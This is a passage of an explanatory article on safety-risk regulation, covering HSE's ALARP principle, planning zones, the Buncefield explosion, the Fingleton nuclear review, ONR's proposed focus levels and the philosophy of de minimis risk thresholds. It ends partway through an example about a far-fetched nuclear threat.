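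For accidents that kill many people, HSE's guidance favoured using the average number of deaths a year over the graph of deaths against frequency. The inspector multiplies the deaths in each accident by its chance of happening in a year and adds up the results. The plant in the earlier example, with its fire, explosion and gas cloud, would cause an average of 0.029 deaths a year. HSE's upper boundary works out at about 0.075, so the plant would be tolerable if ALARP by this measure, although the gas cloud alone made it intolerable on the graph. HSE chose the average because research had cast doubt on giving extra weight to large accidents, a question that also divided researchers on rail.

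The withdrawn guidance also said HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements justified only by societal risk, though operators should make the cheaper ones voluntarily. HSE's note for inspectors of major hazards is stricter and requires a measure if either individual or societal risk justifies it.

According to that note, the risk is ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify another reasonable precaution. The result therefore depends on whether they have considered the relevant accidents.

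### What may be built nearby

Building houses beside a plant can increase the danger even if the operator has made the plant safer. HSE therefore advises local councils on planning applications near hazardous sites. It draws contours around each site that join places with equal risk, measured as the yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or poison. Such a dose would seriously injure some people and might kill the most vulnerable.

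| Zone | Chance of a dangerous dose at the zone's outer edge, per year | What HSE advises against |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1 in 100,000 | Most new housing, schools and hospitals |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | Estates of more than 30 homes, schools and hospitals |
| Outer | about 1 in 3 million | Large schools and hospitals, and very large outdoor crowds |

For some sites, HSE draws the zones from how far the effects of a chosen accident would reach, without estimating its probability. Either way, the council decides, and it may approve a development against HSE's advice if it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

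After a fireworks explosion killed 23 people in Enschede in 2000, the Netherlands made its risk limit legally binding. A 2004 decree limited the risk of death at homes, schools, hospitals and other vulnerable buildings to one in a million a year, calculated for an imaginary person who stands at that spot all year without shelter. A general reform of Dutch planning law in 2024 kept the limit. It is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for the public and equal to the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

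Under the Dutch rule, a £5,000 detector would not be enough to let the solvent tank from the first section stay beside its 100 neighbours, because each would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The company would have to bury the tank for £20 million, move it or buy the houses. In Britain, burying the tank would fail the cost test by a wide margin. The Dutch neighbours are guaranteed a limit on their risk whatever safety costs, but they may lose jobs or have less land for housing as a result.

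A binding limit also gives the risk calculation legal force. If two consultants' estimates differ by a factor of ten, a row of houses could be legal under one estimate and illegal under the other. The Dutch authorities therefore prescribe both the software and the failure rates that analysts use. This makes the results consistent, but if the standard method omits a type of accident, every analysis will omit it too.

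### Buncefield

British analysts had left one out at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a large tank with petrol. The gauge stuck, so the staff didn't see the level rise, and an independent switch meant to cut off the flow failed. Petrol poured over the top for more than half an hour and formed a cloud of vapour that spread beyond the site. The cloud exploded at about six the next morning, injuring 43 people and wrecking nearby offices. Nobody died, largely because the offices were almost empty on a Sunday. The damage came to about £1 billion.

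The official investigation found that nobody had expected an explosion of this strength at such a depot. The site's safety report had treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst realistic accident, and HSE had based its planning zones on the same assumption. Omitting the explosion from the calculation had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so any precaution that only served to prevent it would have looked worthless, whatever the disproportion factor. A Dutch limit of one in a million would not have helped either, because analysts would have compared it with a risk estimate that omitted the explosion.

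Good practice was a better guide than the calculation, since operators already knew tanks could overflow and had fitted the switch for that reason. But the people who maintained the switch didn't understand that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and they had left the padlock off after a test. As at Southall, the company had already paid for the device that would have prevented the accident. HSE later extended its planning advice around large petrol depots and now advises against any normally occupied building within 150 metres of the tanks' containment walls.

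## Does the duty drift back towards zero risk?

Many people in the British nuclear industry think ALARP goes wrong there in the opposite way from Buncefield, because operators and inspectors remove risks that barely exist. *A new path for nuclear*, a British Safety Council magazine article, describes a sector that pursues zero risk and pushes ALARP to its limit because a nuclear failure seems so terrible. If so, a duty meant to take account of cost works much like one that ignores cost.

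The government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to look into this. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", with regulators and companies seeking ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. Both had focused on the words "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

ALARP is supposed to become stricter when safety measures get cheaper. The owner of the solvent tank need not bury it for £20 million, because the benefit is only about £56,000, but would have to bury it if a new technique reduced the cost to £50,000. New demands should also become less frequent over time, because each improvement leaves less risk for the next one to remove. The duty would be a ratchet if its demands kept growing even though the remaining benefit no longer justified the cost.

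### How the demands could keep growing

Suppose the designers of one reactor add an expensive filter, perhaps just to avoid an argument. The regulator approves their safety case, so inspectors can cite the filter as relevant good practice when they assess the next reactor. Its designers copy the filter and add something of their own. The standard has risen twice, although the danger is the same and nobody has compared the cost of either addition with its benefit.

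Good practice is not binding, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors often treated it as compulsory, and that some people mistakenly called it "regulatory good practice".

The numerical safety objectives had a similar effect. Regulators halved the objective for radiation workers in 2006 because doses had fallen, so the operators' success led to a stricter target. Officially, inspectors used an objective only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. But ONR also wrote that its objectives reflected "modern standards and expectations", and companies designed their plants to meet them.

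Neither regulators nor companies have much reason to resist a drift towards zero risk. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for a cheaper power station. A company may find it easier to add a safety measure than to prove the measure is unnecessary, especially if it has little competition and can pass the cost on to customers.

ONR's evidence supports much of this account. In its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (Grant, 2025), ONR said that companies don't often challenge its decisions or submit quantitative cost-benefit analyses. A study of its culture that ONR commissioned in 2023 found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. Paul Fyfe, an ONR director, acknowledged to MPs that staff had sometimes sought perfection instead of what was good enough (Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap*, transcript,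 2026). So companies and inspectors often left cost out of the test, but it is less clear how often this changed the result.

### A filter, a ramp and an earthquake

One of Fingleton's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi GE submitted for assessment in Britain. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls this change expensive and says it cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

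If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would cut a neighbour's dose by 0.0001 millisieverts a year. By ONR's usual conversion, that lowers the neighbour's risk of fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million a year. If 10,000 people got the full benefit for 60 years, which is a generous assumption, the filters would prevent 0.003 deaths, worth £7,500 at £2.5 million per death. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the designers would not have to spend more than £75,000, and the filters probably cost far more than that.

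But Fingleton doesn't give the filters' price or estimate how much they would help in an accident. If workers damaged some fuel while moving it, for example, the exhaust might carry much more radioactive material than usual. It is also unclear whether ONR insisted on the filters. Fingleton uses the case to illustrate how companies add precautions to satisfy the regulator instead of defending their original design.

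Inspectors did press for changes to the same reactor's spent fuel pool. Some of them cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp, which would have meant redesigning the whole site, and some alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original pool, but only after the company had spent a lot of time and money on the argument.

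ONR can point to a case where it did not insist on a costly safety measure. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, international safety reviews found that reactors like Sizewell B should have a filtered vent to reduce the public's exposure in a severe accident. Grant reports that the vent would have cost about £40 million, and that ONR agreed with the operator, EDF, that this was disproportionate. EDF would instead install the vent shortly before any extension of the station's life. The delay makes sense under ALARP, because a vent brings more benefit if the reactor will run for another 20 years. But ONR postponed the expense rather than ruling it out.

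Some demands seem excessive because they concern very rare events. Lizzi Collinge, the MP for the area around the Heysham reactors, told Fyfe that ONR seemed risk-averse "to the point of silliness". One of her examples was that a reactor must be able to survive an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. Over 40 years, however, a reactor has about a 1 in 250 chance of experiencing such an earthquake, which is not negligible if the result could be a major release of radiation. Grant makes a similar point about Fukushima, where nobody could tell from the reactors' many years of operation how they would cope with a tsunami expected once in several thousand years.

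### What the taskforce proposed

Of Fingleton's 47 recommendations, numbers 6 to 8 deal most directly with ALARP. Under recommendation 6, the government would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct ONR to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

This would bring ALARP close to a de minimis rule. If the same policy applied to the solvent tank, an inspector would normally have to accept the buried tank without its £50 seal. But a direction to a regulator doesn't amend the 1974 Act, so a court might still decide the company should have bought the seal.

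Under Recommendation 7, the regulators would review all their numerical targets and bring them into line with international levels. Companies would become responsible for identifying good practice, including from other dangerous industries such as oil and gas.

Fingleton argues that ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public is far below what other countries use. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), for example, recommends planning for no more than 0.3 millisieverts from a single source. But the ICRP's figure is a ceiling, and operators must keep reducing doses below it where they reasonably can, while ONR's is the level at which inspectors stop asking for further reductions. The comparison is fair only to the extent that companies treated ONR's figure as a requirement, as Fingleton says they did.

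Recommendation 8 would replace the gross-disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. Fingleton noted the doubts about the word "gross" in the factory noise case and added that no other country uses the concept, but Ireland's energy regulator has a "Gross Disproportion Factor" in its guidance. Nail pointed out that the change could matter well beyond the nuclear industry, because the 1974 Act covers all employers.

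Dropping "gross" would do little about the waste that Fingleton describes. For risks near the broadly acceptable level, regulators already use a factor of about 1 or 2, and the filters would probably fail the test even with a factor of 10. The change would matter most for people whose risk is nearly intolerable, for whom regulators now use a factor of at least 10.

The new test would also take into account whether a precaution "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". At present, a company that can't afford the £5,000 detector must stop using its tank. Under Fingleton's test, the company could argue that the tank is useful and that requiring the detector would end its use. This argument is more persuasive for a power station that replaces polluting gas than for a company that is short of money, but the proposed wording covers both.

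### What the government accepted

In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, but it was more cautious than Fingleton on ALARP.

| Question | Fingleton, November 2025 | Government, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines tolerable risk for nuclear sites? | The government | The government, after advice from an independent expert panel |
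| Are broadly acceptable risks automatically ALARP? | Yes, unless there are strong reasons against | The panel will consider it |
| What happens to "grossly disproportionate"? | "Proportionate" replaces it | A legal definition, after consultation |

The government also ruled out changes to the legal dose limits, HSE's general risk boundaries and the linear no-threshold model. But it wrote that ONR's target led regulators to impose upgrades with "no health benefits". Under the linear no-threshold model, even a tiny reduction in dose has some benefit, so it would have been more accurate to say the benefits were too small to justify the cost.

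The government promised that a new definition of proportionality would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. That promise will be hard to reconcile with a weaker test. If burying the solvent tank cost £200,000, for example, the company might have to do it under the present test but not under a test of simple proportion, and the neighbours would be at greater risk. The government could keep its promise by leaving the test much as it is, or by showing that companies would use the savings to protect the same people better in other ways.

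The government also plans to let ONR consider energy security, economic growth and the climate. ONR currently cannot count the harm from gas burned while Britain waits for a reactor. Fingleton estimated that one Hinkley Point C reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year if it replaced gas. But a regulator that must consider growth may find it harder to refuse an important project. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers raised this kind of concern in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), where they considered how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

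### From "objectives" to "focus levels"

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published its own proposals in July, in its *ONR Consultation Document* (2026). It would rename its "basic safety objectives" as "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they are meant to guide inspectors' attention and are not targets for companies. It would also raise several of them. The last column of the table converts the new levels into a yearly risk of fatal cancer, using ONR's figures of 5% per sievert for the public and 4% for workers.

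| Who receives the dose | Old objective (millisieverts) | Proposed focus level (millisieverts) | Risk at the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public, in a year of normal operation | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| An employee who doesn't work with radiation, in a year of normal operation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A member of the public, from a fault that the plant's design must allow for | 0.01 | 0.1 | Depends on how often the fault happens |
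| Someone on the site, from the same kind of fault | 0.1 | 0.5 | Depends on how often the fault happens |

The new public level of 0.1 millisieverts is slightly more than a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight. ONR chose it after considering likely doses around existing and modern sites and how accurately anyone can measure them. ONR did not claim that radiation is less dangerous than it previously thought.

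Inspectors should not seek further improvements if the risk is below a focus level and the estimate of that risk is credible. The company's legal duty would not change.

The higher figure doesn't fit the rest of the draft. ONR still puts the broadly acceptable boundary at a risk of one in a million a year and describes the focus level as the same boundary, but by its own method a dose of 0.1 millisieverts carries five times that risk. The focus level for accidents remains one in a million, so inspectors would tolerate a higher risk to the same neighbour from routine discharges than from accidents before asking for improvements.

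Renaming the figure may do more than changing it to prevent another case like the filters, because designers are less likely to aim for a figure that nobody calls an objective. If the reactor's neighbours were already going to receive less than 0.02 millisieverts, the old guidance should have settled that case too.

The government wanted the expert panel to report by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for the findings when it published its draft in late July. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. By early December there was no sign that the panel had reported or that the promised summer consultation on gross disproportion had opened. ONR's own consultation closed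 on 18 September, and it plans to publish the final principles by the end of the year.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has issued a policy reminding inspectors that the law doesn't prescribe "relevant good practice". In November, regulators and nuclear companies replied jointly to the chancellor, who had asked them to address excessive risk aversion. ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) describes this as the first such joint response. A joint reply is an odd first step, given Fingleton's complaint that regulators and companies did not argue with each other enough.

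### How much has the ratchet cost?

Fingleton wrote that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and named regulation as a central cause of the industry's decline. The think tank Policy Exchange, which supports reform, goes further. Its *Fingleton Review Comment* blames disproportion factors of 10 and 2, together with a similar environmental rule, for a "dramatic" effect on the price of Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. The published figures are much less informative than these claims suggest.

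| Example | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake protection at an Atomic Weapons Establishment facility | £94 million and nine months saved | The saving after the operator argued for less demanding controls |
| Filtered vent at Sizewell B | £40 million | The expected cost of a device that ONR agreed to postpone |
| Filters on the Hitachi GE reactor | None | Fingleton calls them "expensive" |
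| Dispute over the same reactor's fuel pool | None | Fingleton describes the extra time and cost as "significant" |
| Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C | £46 billion and at least £40 billion | The whole cost of both power stations |

The £94 million saving is the best evidence that companies can end up with unnecessary costs if they don't object. But outsiders can't check it, because Fingleton didn't reference the evidence for the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The totals for the two power stations don't show how much ALARP added.

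The government expects better coordination between regulators, repeated use of proven designs and simpler environmental permits to save "hundreds of millions of pounds" at the two stations. Even £900 million would be about 1% of their combined cost. That forecast doesn't cover changes to the ALARP test, which might save more or less than this. The cost of a ratchet is also hard to isolate, because one demand early in the design can alter buildings, pipes and the construction schedule.

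Dorfman (2025) argues in *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape* that the taskforce gave no evidence that regulation caused the delays and rising costs, which the builders' incompetence and problems with the designs could explain. Fingleton acknowledged that regulation is not the only factor, but never estimated its share.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex make a broader objection in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They point out that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with alternatives, which they consider cheaper and faster. They also say the taskforce called the current approach to risk overly cautious without giving evidence that readers could easily check. In their view, an unstated reason for the reforms is to sustain the industrial base for Britain's nuclear submarines.

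The missing comparison doesn't affect whether the filters were worth their price. It matters much more if regulators are to excuse a precaution because a reactor is good for the climate. Fingleton counted 4.8 million tonnes of carbon by assuming that the reactor replaces gas. If Britain would otherwise build wind farms, most of that benefit disappears.

Stirling and Johnstone add that nuclear risks have often turned out to be real after officials denied them. This is a good reason for caution about accidents analysts might have overlooked, as they did at Buncefield, but a weaker reason to reduce a routine dose from 0.02 millisieverts to 0.01. Even if radiation were ten times as harmful as scientists think, that reduction would lower the risk by only about 1 in 200,000 a year.

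Fyfe told MPs that nothing in the taskforce's report required ONR to lower its standards. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer who served on the taskforce, argued that simpler documents would make plants safer, because thousands of pages are little help in an emergency. He may well be right about paperwork, but an operator who leaves out a filter accepts slightly more risk, even if that is the right decision.

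### The American retreat from ALARA

The United States is going further. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations, and his Executive Order 14300 signalled a move away from ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA is one result. McDermott reported that ALARA applies to hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials as well as to nuclear plants.

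The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Brumfiel quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who calls ALARA "a fair idea" but says that in practice it forced companies to adopt increasingly strict protection. Fingleton made the same complaint about ALARP.

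The rule was still a proposal at the end of August. In early September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counted eight rules open for comment over the summer and said the NRC had nearly finished proposing the changes the order requires. The nuclear industry wants other countries to reconsider low doses too. In November, the World Nuclear Association asked the ICRP and national regulators to adopt a simpler approach to low doses that is proportionate to the risk.

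Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, reports that trade unions, public health groups and environmental groups around the world are urging their governments not to follow the American example. Webb argues that recent evidence shows existing standards underestimate the danger to workers and the public, so regulators should tighten them. The unions have particular reason to object because workers can legally receive much higher doses than the public.

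The evidence that the duty drifts towards zero risk mostly concerns very small doses, which ONR's focus levels address without abolishing the duty. Dropping ALARA would also affect people who receive much larger doses, for whom a cheap shield or a shorter shift could prevent far more harm than the filters on the Hitachi GE reactor. The NRC's "graded approach" would still protect workers whose doses come close to the limit, but protection for workers further below it would depend on the specific steps the new rule requires.

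## When may a risk be ignored altogether?

ONR's focus levels leave the operator's legal duty in place, but a de minimis cutoff removes it. Often nobody even has to study a risk below the cutoff. In the United States the most common cutoff is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime.

### Where one in a million came from

The figure goes back to two researchers at the US National Cancer Institute, who proposed a "virtually safe" dose of a cancer-causing chemical and chose a risk of 1 in 100 million (Mantel and Bryan, 1961). IUPAC still lists "virtually safe dose" as another meaning of de minimis.

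Mantel and Bryan started with an animal experiment in which, say, 100 animals receive a dose and none develops a tumour. The dose might still cause tumours in 4.5% of animals, since at that rate about one such experiment in a hundred would find none. They took this pessimistic figure, assumed that the risk falls slowly at first as the dose shrinks, and calculated that people could receive about 1/8,000 of the animals' dose without exceeding the target risk. They admitted that the target was arbitrary, and Mantel later said "we just pulled it out of a hat", according to Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

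In 1973 the FDA proposed to use the same figure for drugs given to farm animals. The no-residue rule for carcinogenic animal drugs left the agency to decide how sensitive the tests must be. Its final rule in 1977 relaxed the figure to one in a million. The toxicologist Joseph Rodricks traces the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's former chief lawyer. If all 220 million Americans had eaten meat with residues at the new limit for life, about 220 would have developed cancer from it, compared with about two at the limit proposed in 1973.

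The choice of curve mattered as much as the choice of cutoff. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, the looser cutoff raised the permitted dose only about sevenfold, to 1/1,100 of the dose the animals received. In 1979 the FDA proposed replacing the curve with a straight line, on which halving the dose only halves the risk. For the same experiment and the looser cutoff, the straight line gives a permitted dose of 1/45,000 of the animals' dose, which is lower than Mantel and Bryan's curve gives at 1 in 100 million.

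Other agencies borrowed the FDA's figure of one in a million, but Kelly found none that had documented where it came from. Kelly also points out that the FDA had meant it as a level of essentially no risk, but some politicians later treated it as the most risk that anyone should accept. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill from around 1990 that would have closed any factory causing an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, although a newborn American's chance of being killed by a falling aircraft was four times higher.

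*Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) collects the cutoffs that American agencies use. It also includes the floods that engineers ignore when they design a levee.

| Agency and hazard | Whose risk, or which event | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, carcinogens in the air | The most exposed person, over a lifetime | 1 in a million |
| EPA, abandoned waste sites | A person with the highest exposure that is reasonably likely, over a lifetime | 1 in a million |
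| FDA, carcinogens in food that the Delaney Clause doesn't cover | A consumer at the 90th percentile, over a lifetime | 1 in a million |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), carcinogens at work | A worker exposed for a whole career | Well below 1 in 1,000 |
| Army Corps of Engineers, many levees | A flood too large for the levee, in any one year | 1 in 100 |

The last figure is small only because it covers a single year. Over 70 years, a family living behind such a levee has about an even chance of seeing a flood larger than the levee was designed to hold.

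In practice the agencies also considered how many people were exposed. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens. When few people were exposed, agencies never acted on an individual lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000. When the whole country was exposed, they acted on risks down to about 1 in a million.

### What the courts allowed

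American courts let agencies ignore trivial risks before they refused to let the FDA do so for cancer-causing dyes. The FDA had banned a plastic drinks bottle because traces of acrylonitrile, one of its ingredients, would migrate into the drink, and the agency believed the law gave it no choice. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit told it to reconsider, because the commissioner could disregard a migration so small that it clearly raised no safety concern. The FDA approved bottles of this kind in 1984.

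A month after *Monsanto*, the same court decided *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a case about Clean Air Act permits. It held that agencies can usually exempt trivial cases "when the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid. EPA then exempted, for example, changes to a large plant that add less than 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. But the court did not let agencies skip a rule merely because its benefits, though real, were smaller than its costs. The exception therefore covers less than ALARP. It would excuse a company from fitting a £50 seal that achieved nothing, but not from a £20 million burial that saved a life.

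The Supreme Court went further in the benzene case of 1980, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. OSHA had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first show that the existing limit left a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be.

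Stevens compared the risk of a single drink with the risk of a long-term habit. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years drinks about 128,000 glasses. At a risk of one in a billion per glass, the total risk is about 1 in 8,000. If all Americans had drunk that much in 1980, the water would have killed more than one of them a day on average.

Stevens said that he was not prescribing a number, but OSHA has used one in a thousand as a guide ever since. The ruling also required the agency to prove that a risk was large enough to matter. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would now bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. OSHA spent years on a new assessment and in 1987 brought back the limit of one part per million. It estimated that a career at the old limit, whose risk it had earlier failed to prove significant, would cause about 95 extra leukaemia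 deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the rate in Stevens's example. It estimated that the new limit would reduce this to about 10.

In *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, Ricci, Cox and Baram (1987) complained that Congress still gave agencies too little guidance on which risks they could ignore. They wanted cutoffs that accounted for risk to the whole population as well as to each person.

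### "Below regulatory concern"

The NRC tried to write such a cutoff for radiation. In 1985 Congress told it to find a quicker way to exempt waste that was barely radioactive. Its July 1990 policy also let it exempt consumer products, recycled materials and old nuclear sites as "below regulatory concern".

An exempt practice could give any one person no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year, the same dose as ONR's proposed focus level for the public (a risk of 1 in 200,000). For products that might reach very many people, the limit was 0.01 millisieverts, partly because one person might use several of them. The NRC also took account of large populations by limiting the sum of everybody's doses from each practice to 10 sieverts a year, enough to cause about half a death. But 20 exempt practices could still have caused ten deaths a year.

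Opponents expected radioactive waste to end up in ordinary landfills and radioactive metal in household goods, with no labels to help people avoid them. Several states passed their own bans. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate with its critics, but leading environmental groups refused to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and confirmed that states could regulate low-level waste even if the NRC exempted it.

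*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in an earlier National Academies volume, had warned that public acceptance might be the main obstacle to such cutoffs. The dispute was about who would bear the risk as well as how large it was. The nuclear industry would have saved money on disposal, while people living near the landfills would have received the radiation and little benefit. Smoke detectors also contain radioactive material, and the NRC lets people own them without a licence. But the people exposed to that radiation are also the ones the detector might save from a fire.

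### Adding up what everyone ignores

A one-in-a-million yearly risk of death causes an average of 60 deaths a year across 60 million people, even though it seems negligible to each person who faces it. If preventing a death is valued at £2.5 million, removing the risk would be worth £150 million a year.

Risks also add up for each person. Somebody exposed to a thousand risks of 1 in a million a year has a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times what HSE would tolerate for a member of the public. A regulator who looked at those risks one at a time would ignore them all. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, called this a gap between the nominal cutoff and the actual one. He thought cutoffs would usually do good or no harm, but that regulators should judge them by the portfolio of risks they let through.

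The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more alarming example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe, and the engineers ignore chances that small. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn the problem into a dilemma. Suppose a new chemical carries a risk of death of one in a million per person per year, and 6,000 districts of 10,000 people each decide separately whether to ignore it. Each district has only about a 1 in 100 chance of a death each year, so each might reasonably call the risk trivial. Across all the districts, however, about 60 people die each year. A decision-maker who considers everyone at once would see those deaths, but a proper assessment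 would then have to include future generations and all the other chemicals people will meet. No regulator can do that, and attempting it would defeat the cutoff's purpose of making assessment easier.

### Dividing a risk until it disappears

The answer can also depend on how somebody describes the risk. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a person who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses of that age has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, the risk of releasing asbestos is too large to ignore. But if the person lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each risk is 1 in 20,000, and the person can ignore both.

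An ordinary calculation of expected harm doesn't have this problem, because the two halves add up to the same total. Listing the outcomes in more detail doesn't fix the cutoff. If the person distinguishes every possible mixture and quantity of dust, each outcome, including the harmless ones, becomes so unlikely that the cutoff removes it.

Some philosophers would ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other possible outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. But if the outcomes are described in so much detail that all of them are about equally unlikely, the rule removes none.

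Regulators have a more practical solution: they fix the description in advance. HSE compares the total risk from a plant with its boundaries, so an operator can't turn a risk of 1 in 100,000 into 20 negligible ones by listing 20 different leaks. The regulator must also decide what counts as one plant, or the operator could divide the risk again by splitting the site among 20 companies.

### Looking for a better line

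In *What is a de minimis risk?* (2002), the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected the usual ways of setting the threshold. One is to ignore any artificial risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon in houses, are serious, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

Another proposal is to ignore harm that scientists could never detect. Hansson (2000) objects in *Seven Myths of Risk* that undetectable harm can kill as many people as detectable harm. He imagines three substances, each of which gives a fatal cancer to five people out of 1,000. Substance A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the five victims. Substance B raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Hansson says statisticians would notice the increase but couldn't tell which five people the substance had harmed. (This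 is optimistic, since chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about one time in 12.) Substance C raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance.

Hansson estimates that studies of human populations can miss a fatal risk as high as 1 in 100 if the disease is common. That is 10,000 times the usual cutoff of one in a million, so the absence of a known risk is very weak evidence that the risk is negligible. He criticises the Health Physics Society, an American professional body, for advising in 1996 against estimating risks for lifetime doses below 100 millisieverts on top of natural background. Such a dose could carry a fatal cancer risk of up to 1 in 200, according to ONR's conversion from dose to risk.

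Peterson also thought that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, since it could mean ignoring a risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher. This is his weakest objection, because speed limits are just as arbitrary and still useful. He proposed a vague threshold instead, with some risks clearly below it, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even that risk can be ignored depends on population size. In an imaginary population of 100 billion billion, it would kill 100 million people.

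### Why should small risks follow different rules?

Adler asks why there should be a threshold at all. In an ordinary calculation of expected welfare, the weight given to an accident shrinks smoothly towards zero as the accident becomes less likely, so there is no probability below which it suddenly stops counting.

The same is true if people have a moral right not to be put in danger. That right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive to work, but Adler thinks that large benefits should override it, and that it should still apply when the risk is small. One of his examples is a polluting process that is cheaper than the clean alternative. The table extends this example, with each death valued at $6 million.

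| Version of the process | Highest individual risk | Extra deaths a year | Value of those deaths | Money saved a year | Saving for each dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | $1.17 |
| Much safer | 1 in a million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $70 million | $117 |
| Much safer, but saves little | 1 in a million | 0.1 | $600,000 | $700,000 | $1.17 |

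Adler would require the saving to exceed the harm by a large factor, much like the disproportion factor in ALARP. The second version might then be acceptable, but the first and third would not. A cutoff just above one in a million would allow both the second and the third, although the third puts people in danger for almost no benefit.

Hansson reaches a similar position from the point of view of the person at risk. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, and that this right should normally be overridden only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. A factory's profits would not justify exposing its neighbours to any risk, however small.

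Lundgren and Stefánsson add a case where the safer option costs no more. Two paints for a playground are identical in price and quality, but one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. A rule that completely ignores this risk treats the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong.

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests using the ignored risks to break ties. This rule selects the safer paint only if the two paints are otherwise exactly equal. If the dangerous paint were £1 cheaper, the rule would choose it. Yet if the safer paint prevents a one-in-a-million chance of a child's death, it is worth paying £2.50 more for, even without a disproportion factor.

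### Nuclear war on the way to the shops

The best theoretical case for a cutoff concerns disasters that are enormous but far-fetched. Smith describes a stranger who demands someone's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if the person refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and the war would kill several billion people, refusing would lead to several deaths on average. An ordinary expected-value calculation therefore favors handing over the wallet.

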